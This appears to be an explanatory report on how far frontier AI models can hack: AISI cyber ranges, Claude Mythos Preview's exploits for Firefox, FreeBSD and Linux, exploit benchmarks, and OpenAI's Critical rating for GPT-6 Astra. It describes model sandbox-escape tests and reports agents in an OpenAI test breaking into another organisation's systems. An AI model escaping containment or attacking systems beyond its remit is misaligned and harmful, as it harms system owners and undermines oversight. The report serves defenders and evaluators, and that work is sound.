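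Researchers need tasks that a model sometimes fails to find the point where its success rate falls to 80 per cent. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a forum post that applies the same method to other hacking tasks, combines five sets of tasks for this reason, ranging from commands that take seconds to challenges that take hours. AISI kept its low limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because the newest models succeeded so often without the limit that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

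When AISI raised that limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is partly an extrapolation, because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the May suite. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time by more than a third. A published doubling time therefore depends on the models, tasks and token limits used, and it would be a mistake to use it to predict when AI will attack real companies.

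### What the results mean for a real company

AISI concluded from the first full solution that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. Presumably almost no novice could complete a route that takes an expert 20 hours, so the uplift for a novice who delegates the whole attack would be close to the model's own success rate. AISI didn't test novices, so this is an inference, but the uplift seems unlikely to be small.

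Companies therefore can't dismiss an attack path because it is long or tedious, but they can still block it. The weaknesses on the planted route have ordinary fixes, and AISI recommends regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. However, a real network may have other paths, and the range doesn't help companies find them.

The results don't show that an agent could take over a well-defended company. The Last Ones is much smaller than many corporate networks, has no defenders or defensive software, and doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm.

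Other tests give mixed evidence about how much detection would help. Irregular tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model's success rate averaged 98 per cent on simulated network attacks but 54 per cent on challenges about evading defences. One of OpenAI's simulated networks temporarily locks out an agent that triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed this test, which requires at least one success in 16 tries, while the two earlier models that OpenAI compared it with failed. GPT-5.5 could have passed even if it was caught in most of its tries.

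*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, also found that agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences. They still left warning signs, varied greatly from one attempt to the next and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise considered AI attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. But the NCSC published that view in March 2026, before Mythos Preview's results, and noisy attacks are easy to detect only if a company monitors its network, which many of the small, weakly defended companies that resemble The Last Ones probably don't do.

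### How far open-weight models trail

The first models to complete The Last Ones were closed, meaning their developers control access to them. A developer can monitor how people use a closed model, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders a chance to find weaknesses with the best closed models and fix them before anyone can use the same abilities without restrictions. Suppose a company uses a closed model in January to show that an attack path is feasible, and needs five months to replace the vulnerable system. It finishes in time if open-weight models lag by seven months, but is exposed for a month if they lag by four. Defenders would have even less time if criminals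 got around a closed model's safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On the shorter hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The step count also doesn't show whether an agent that stalls on a range lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

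A lag in months implies a rough difference in ability. If open and closed models both follow the 4.7-month doubling trend, a lag of L months makes the closed model's time horizon 2^(L/4.7) times as long as the open model's. That is about 2.4 to 4.4 times as long for a lag of six to ten months, and about 1.8 to 2.8 times for a lag of four to seven months. After a sudden jump like the one in April 2026, the difference would be larger, even if the lag stayed the same.

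AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones would cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model has some chance of finishing, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models of its time.

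Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones range soon afterwards, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

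The gap was wider in exploit development. In a test using 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, the strongest models managed to run code of their choice in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A model can therefore complete a network attack that relies on familiar weaknesses even if it is well behind the strongest models at writing difficult exploits.

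In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared Moonshot's next model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Mythos 5 dated from June and represented the best closed models at the time. The two models performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that openly available models had become more capable but still lagged behind closed models by about as much as before.

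One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows baseline security guidance. Its defences include real-time antivirus software on every machine, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to tell which model is better, but the results show that basic defences no longer reliably stop a model that anyone can download. Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful attempt.

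Moonshot had tried to limit this risk. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, and that it aimed not to release open weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched a closed model from June, which is consistent with that aim. Without a version trained on the removed material, nobody can tell how much difference the removal made. The model still attacked the simulated networks, and AISI found that it refused none of the tasks.

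## Claude Mythos Preview and working exploits for real software

In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The company thought this gave defenders the advantage, because they could use the model to fix flaws that attackers couldn't yet use it to exploit, but it doubted that the gap would last long. A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which closed much of the gap.

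The March judgement came from two weeks' work on the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits for them. It produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

### The Firefox test, repeated with a stronger model

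When Anthropic repeated the test, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and got partial control of the program another 29 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's system card, its safety documentation for the model, describes the set-up. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and had five trials starting from each group. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which code on a web page should never be able to do. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148.

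Mythos Preview's 181 successes came from 250 trials, a rate of 72 per cent. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card's results, reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. It also reports that Opus 4.6 got at least partial control in 15.2 per cent of trials, against 84 per cent for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 therefore produced a full exploit in about one in 19 of the trials where it got at least partial control, and Mythos Preview in about six in seven.

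Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the trial started from. Anthropic ran the test again without those two, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it managed to run its own code through four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 managed this with one, unreliably. The 72 per cent therefore mostly measures how reliably the model picks out the most promising flaw and exploits it. That ability is still useful to an attacker, because one good flaw is enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better once the two best flaws were removed. Anthropic suspects that it had recognised them as the best candidates but wasted its effort on them.

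The model attacked only Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages, inside a program that imitated the browser process that displays a page. Anthropic left out the sandbox around that process and the browser's other layered defences. A successful exploit would therefore not have been enough on its own to take over a user's computer, and an attacker would have had to combine it with other exploits. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said an attacker would also have had to combine the flaws Opus 4.6 found in February with others.

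Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview has also built the longer kind of chain, in one case combining four vulnerabilities in a web browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This is a much stronger claim than the Firefox score, but outsiders could not check it in April because Anthropic withheld the details until the flaws were patched. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its exploits so it can later prove that it already had them.

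### Crashes, and flaws that already had patches

Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

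Claude Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as the older models at the bottom of the scale. At the top, it succeeded on ten of the 7,000 entry points, while the older models succeeded on none. That is only one in 700, but these projects are heavily tested, and an attacker who doesn't mind which program to break into can try them all.

A different test used known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Known flaws matter because many machines go unpatched for months, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 such flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked which looked exploitable. The model chose 40. Anthropic then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using other vulnerabilities if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help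 after the first request. Anthropic reports no attempts on the other 60, so the test doesn't show whether the model was right to reject them.

One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. The model may have succeeded partly from memory, since in a few cases it referred to published accounts of how to exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains much of the success, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for zero-days.

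The two Linux exploits that Anthropic published also needed a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't grant. Without that permission, the attack path isn't feasible, even on an unpatched machine. Carlini and colleagues say they are reporting other exploits of similar complexity that need no special permission, so withholding the network-administration permission is worthwhile but doesn't replace patching.

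These tests measure what the model can do alone. There is less evidence on how much it helps people. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This shows that a novice can get such an exploit by delegating the work, but not how often, because there is no count of failed attempts.

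### What an attempt revealed about FreeBSD

FreeBSD is an operating system often used on servers. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old zero-day in its file-sharing service and wrote an exploit for it, again with no help after the initial request. With the exploit, anyone who could reach the service over the internet could take complete control of the server without an account. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

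The flaw lets incoming data overrun the space set aside for it. Operating systems commonly guard against this with a stack canary, a check value placed next to the data. An overrun changes the value, and the system stops before the attacker gains control. The vulnerable function had no canary, because FreeBSD's build settings add them only to some functions. Carlini and colleagues admit that from the source code they might have judged the flaw unexploitable because of canaries. FreeBSD also lacked another common protection, which loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory.

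FreeBSD uses stack canaries, but that was irrelevant to this path. Feasibility depends on whether a defence covers the particular step in the software as built. Carlini and colleagues say that they noticed the gap only by attempting the exploit. A careful reviewer could probably have found it with less effort by looking for the canary in the compiled program, but would first have had to doubt that it was there. An attempt doesn't require that doubt, because it tests every assumption on the path, including those that nobody thought to write down.

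People can misjudge the severity of a flaw in a similar way. An automated tool recorded one of the published Linux flaws as an error that let a program read memory outside its limits, because the tool reported only the first forbidden action it detected. The same error also let the program change that memory, which is far more useful to an attacker.

A working exploit shows how severe a flaw is, at least in the configuration tested, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much weaker. It collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, it gave AI agents an input that triggered the flaw and two hours to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws with standard defences off.

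The researchers told Epoch AI that 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws were probably exploitable under those conditions. If the true figure is 65 per cent, about 584 were exploitable and Mythos Preview exploited 27 per cent of them. It failed on 741 flaws, of which about 427 were exploitable all the same. The chance that a flaw is exploitable after one failed attempt is then

427 / 741 ≈ 58 per cent,

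down from 65 per cent before the attempt. A defender who closes a report because the best available model couldn't exploit the flaw would be wrong more often than right. Other models and longer runs confirmed part of this, because they raised the number of exploited flaws from 157 to 239.

AI models may also give up too soon. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Even correctly judging one flaw unexploitable may give little protection. In 69 further cases, Mythos Preview took control of the target through a flaw other than the one it had been given.

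Mozilla avoids the problem by rarely building exploits. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that its engineers rate a flaw as high-severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error, and assume that anyone who tries hard enough could exploit it. This lowers the risk of dismissing a flaw that attackers could exploit and leaves more time for repairs, but it also means Mozilla fixes some flaws that no attacker could have used. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in spring 2026, which a project with two volunteers can't match. A project that small has good reason to fix flaws with exploits first, as long as it keeps the others in the queue.

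### Where Mythos Preview failed

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans of the code it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's defence in depth, the several layers of protection that an attacker has to get through one after another. All of the model's successful Linux exploits started from an account on the machine.

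The model also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets a cloud provider run several customers' systems on one computer and keep them apart. The flaw lets a malicious customer write into the host computer's memory, which could easily crash the host and might also serve as one step in a chain of exploits. Cloud customers depend heavily on this separation, so the failure is reassuring, though Anthropic doesn't report how many times the model tried.

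Outside testers checked whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could escape from sandboxes. According to Anthropic's system card, the model was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, against a properly configured sandbox with modern patches, it found no new exploit.

Time limits make all of these failures harder to interpret. In *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but when Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits well after two. The outside testers also saw its performance keep rising up to their token limit.

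### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues use results like these to distinguish two kinds of defence. Some defences work by making an attack slow and tedious. A model can do tedious work quickly and cheaply, and in many copies at once, so these defences may become much weaker. Others impose a hard barrier that more work doesn't overcome. As examples, they cite the unpredictable placement of the kernel in memory and a rule that a program can't both write to a piece of memory and run it as code.

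An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past a tedious defence, but a hard barrier stops every attempt until the attacker finds a way around it, such as a second vulnerability.

That exception matters because Mythos Preview got past one of the defences that Carlini and colleagues call hard. In one local Linux exploit, it used one vulnerability to find where the kernel was in memory and others to take control. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of the model combining two, three or four vulnerabilities in this way. A hard barrier therefore protects less when attackers can find more flaws to combine, and AI helps them find more. Because the chances of finding each flaw multiply, tripling the chance for each would make a complete three-flaw chain 27 times as likely, even if the barriers stayed the same.

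The remote Linux failure fits this account. Someone with an account on a machine can interact with its kernel in many more ways than someone sending it data from outside, and so probably has more flaws to choose from. But the failure also fits a simpler explanation, that remote exploits are harder and the model wasn't quite good enough. The FreeBSD case doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because the relevant defences were absent.

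Calling a defence hard because it held, or tedious because it fell, risks being circular. Firefox provides a fairer test, because Mozilla chose the defence before the models attacked it. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in its privileged part. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla changed the design so that these objects were locked by default. Its logs later showed that AI models had made many attempts at this kind of escape, and that the change had blocked them all. The models did find other ways out of the sandbox, starting from the assumption that an attacker already controlled the process inside it.

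*ExploitGym* measures the effect of the standard defences. Wang and colleagues took the flaws each model had exploited with the defences off and tested them again with the defences on.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
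| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's exploits and about 83 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Their true effect is probably a little smaller, because a model that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. The four weakest models in the study, including Opus 4.6, produced 38 exploits in total, all of which failed once the defences were on.

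Whether a defence is hard to overcome or merely tedious also depends on the program. Wang and colleagues saw agents get past the random placement of programs in memory partly by repeated guessing, so that defence is merely tedious to overcome wherever an attacker can make enough guesses.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, along with the patch for each, and kept V8's deployed defences on. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of them to run code of its choice, while publicly available models almost never did. Such an exploit gives control of roughly one browser tab, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

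Lee also looked closely at some of the exploits. For one flaw, he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed a more reliable approach but quickly dismissed it as too complex. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview carried it out. The complexity had deterred two experts but didn't make the approach impossible, and Carlini and colleagues expect this kind of protection to weaken.

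### How large an advance it was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this disagreement partly to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

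The gain in finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview's report on the heavily checked curl library led to only one confirmed flaw, which was of low severity, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

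Mozilla's figures have the same problem. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in one release. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved system for directing them and filtering their results. That system had already found serious flaws with Opus 4.6. To isolate the new model's contribution, someone would have to run both models through the same system with the same budget.

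AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes giving small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and only one small model worked out the whole problem.

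Fort had made the task much easier by isolating the relevant function. When he asked whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, he also told the models that the canary and the random placement were missing, the facts a reader of the source code was likely to get wrong. None of the models built a working exploit, and Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show that they could.

A critic then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after FreeBSD had fixed the code. Fort tested six models three times each on the fixed version, and 12 of the 18 runs raised a false alarm. At that rate, if one function in a thousand were flawed, a scanner would produce about 666 false alarms for every real flaw, which would make it useless without further checks.

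In *System Over Model*, Fort answered with a simple scanner that reviews each finding several times. It raised a false alarm in only one of 18 runs on the fixed FreeBSD file, although the set of models was partly different. On the vulnerable file, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with a very cheap model. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic review, and he examined the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model usage. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle.

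This is good evidence that cheap models can find real flaws, but it doesn't contradict the results on exploitation. The Decoder reported that AISLE's work challenged Anthropic's claim to exclusivity but didn't dispute the model's overall performance. If anything, AISLE's findings make better exploitation more worrying. If almost anyone can find flaws cheaply, the remaining obstacle for attackers is exploiting them, and Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation.

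Another objection is that most evaluations of Mythos Preview rely on its developer's own reports, as *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from IAPS, notes. The Firefox, FreeBSD and Linux results all come from Anthropic. University researchers designed *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*, but Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on both. Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts for *ExploitBench*. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview had a file of instructions that the other models lacked, and one AI judge assessed its exploits, while most other models had two. These differences could change its lead over GPT-5.5, but they are unlikely to explain why it produced 157 exploits when Opus 4.6 produced 15.

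In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models with Mythos Preview's abilities to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has since developed newer models, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. The open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind at exploit development in July.

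## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical cyber rating

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra for general use. The model did better than Mythos Preview on *ExploitBench*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy. A company can still release a model rated Critical because the rating describes what the model can do, while the decision to release it depends on whether safeguards make severe harm unlikely enough.

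### How test results become a rating

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company works out how AI could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then describes the abilities that would make such harm more likely and chooses tests for them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject the recommendation.

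OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do rather than setting a score it must reach. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do that by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with sensible protections) or by automating the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

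A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write exploits that work. The second is that it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025. A forum post from that year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. The post also pointed out that AI might help human attackers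 enormously before it automated anything. Within a year and a half, OpenAI had rated one of its models Critical.

Other companies describe the danger differently. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026:

| Company and threshold | Who carries out the attack | What the AI has to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Substantial help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
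| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | The AI, automatically | Reliable exploits for critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or an expert with ample resources | Help exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies that work against hardened targets |
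| OpenAI, Critical | The AI, without human intervention | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or complete new attacks on hardened targets |

The same model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. Meta's threshold depends on how fast defenders can patch, so a model that hasn't changed could fall back below it if they patch faster.

Most of these are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A company could instead set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the risk itself, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. The Forum considers capability a reasonable compromise, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help counts as "significant", what counts as state-of-the-art security, or which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold.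 It also notes that the policies contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

### From the August warning to the release

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach a High cyber rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests on Astra, which was still in development, it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

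OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents running a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

OpenAI therefore paused only parts of Astra's development. The framework's instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it, the company had also judged the new safeguards sufficient. The framework is less clear about what a company should do in the weeks when it only suspects that a model is Critical.

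### OpenAI's own tests

Astra scored 100 per cent on *ExploitBench*, where Mythos Preview had exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A perfect score does not mean that Astra succeeded every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and that one full success earns full marks. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of a perfect score would be

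[1 − (1 − p)⁵]⁴¹,

which is about 50 per cent when p is only 0.56. Astra probably did better than that, because it also got full marks at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of published flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same engine, and exploited that instead. This would still help an attacker facing an unpatched machine, but it is poor evidence that the model can work out a new exploit.

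To check whether Astra had relied on memory, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge ended. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, which it had rated High. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, puts Astra's score at 39 per cent. Memory may not explain the whole fall from 100 per cent, since the newer flaws may be harder. Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploit chains, which it could not have done from memory.

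Another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, is closer to the decisions defenders make about their own barriers. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses as a first layer of containment, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days.

| Type of software | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which execute programs | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Parsers, which read files | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
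| Proxies that control outgoing traffic | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Breaking one of these would not have let the model escape OpenAI's real systems, which have further barriers, including hardened virtual machines. But the top row is worrying for anyone whose sandbox is a single runtime.

The strongest evidence for the rating comes from tests on a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. Security experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from contributing knowledge or ideas, or steering the research. A person usually directs such work, for instance by choosing where to look and stopping the AI from spending days on a dead end.

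In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version under attack lacked some of the protections in the released product, so the result showed only that the attack path was feasible against a configuration ordinary users don't have. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. A defender who had dismissed the first result because of the missing protections would therefore have underestimated the risk to ordinary users.

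In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's accounts differ on how many vulnerabilities this took. *Path to Astra* describes a combination of several, while the system card, published two days later, says one was enough. The difference matters to defenders because if one vulnerability is enough, nothing else on that path stops the attacker.

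These results fit the wording of the Critical threshold fairly well, but not perfectly. The experts' request to try the official release was a small human intervention, and an attacker whose exploit failed on the real product would have thought of it too. It is harder to say whether a browser, a kernel and some other software count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI had reason to err towards the higher rating, because it regards its tests as a lower bound on what a model could do with more time or better tools.

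### Irregular's tests on real systems

The security company Irregular tested Astra independently, with OpenAI's cooperation. Older tests had become uninformative as models improved. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models' success rate on the company's hard tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent by late autumn.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the replacement, which uses real phones, databases, browsers and other products. Nobody plants a flaw in them, so a successful attack may be impossible. Irregular sets the model's starting position, tools and goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides text that the model can reach only by succeeding. It also places markers along the way, such as the name of an app that a browser shouldn't be able to see. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model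 has probably crossed a boundary, even if it never reaches the goal.

This design has a cost. Without a planted flaw, Irregular can't know how hard a challenge is, so it predicts the difficulty beforehand from features such as the strength of the defences and how thoroughly others have searched the code. Individual predictions can be wrong. The products also change as their makers fix them, so only results from the same version of the test and the same time are comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two models on that basis:

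| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 86 solved (38%) | 34 solved (15%) |

There were only seven Elite challenges, so even a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time.

Some of the successes involved zero-days. One let anyone who could reach a widely used database over the network run commands on its server. Astra also found that an app on an up-to-date phone could change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Astra took control of part of a common browser too, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape.

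Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI's browser test appears to contradict this, since Astra successfully attacked the official release with its sandbox on. However, the two companies tested different targets, and OpenAI let dozens of copies of the model work for more than a day. They may also mean different things by "hardened". The rating depends on that word, and the Frontier Model Forum says the industry has not yet defined it precisely. Astra has since solved Zero Energy, the AISI range with no planted attack route, which strengthens the case for the rating.

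### Which part of an attack gets cheaper

Exploits are only one part of an attack. In their 2025 framework for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues follow the whole sequence, from studying a target to breaking in, keeping control, and stealing or destroying something. They then ask which stages take attackers the most resources and whether AI reduces the amount needed.

The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven common kinds of attack, including phishing and zero-day attacks. They used records of past break-ins and experts' cost estimates to find the expensive stages of each attack. The next step is to test whether AI reduces the time or skill that each of these stages requires. They compare this method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

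If stage i of an attack costs cᵢ, and AI cuts that cost by a fraction rᵢ, the attack costs

Σ cᵢ(1 − rᵢ).

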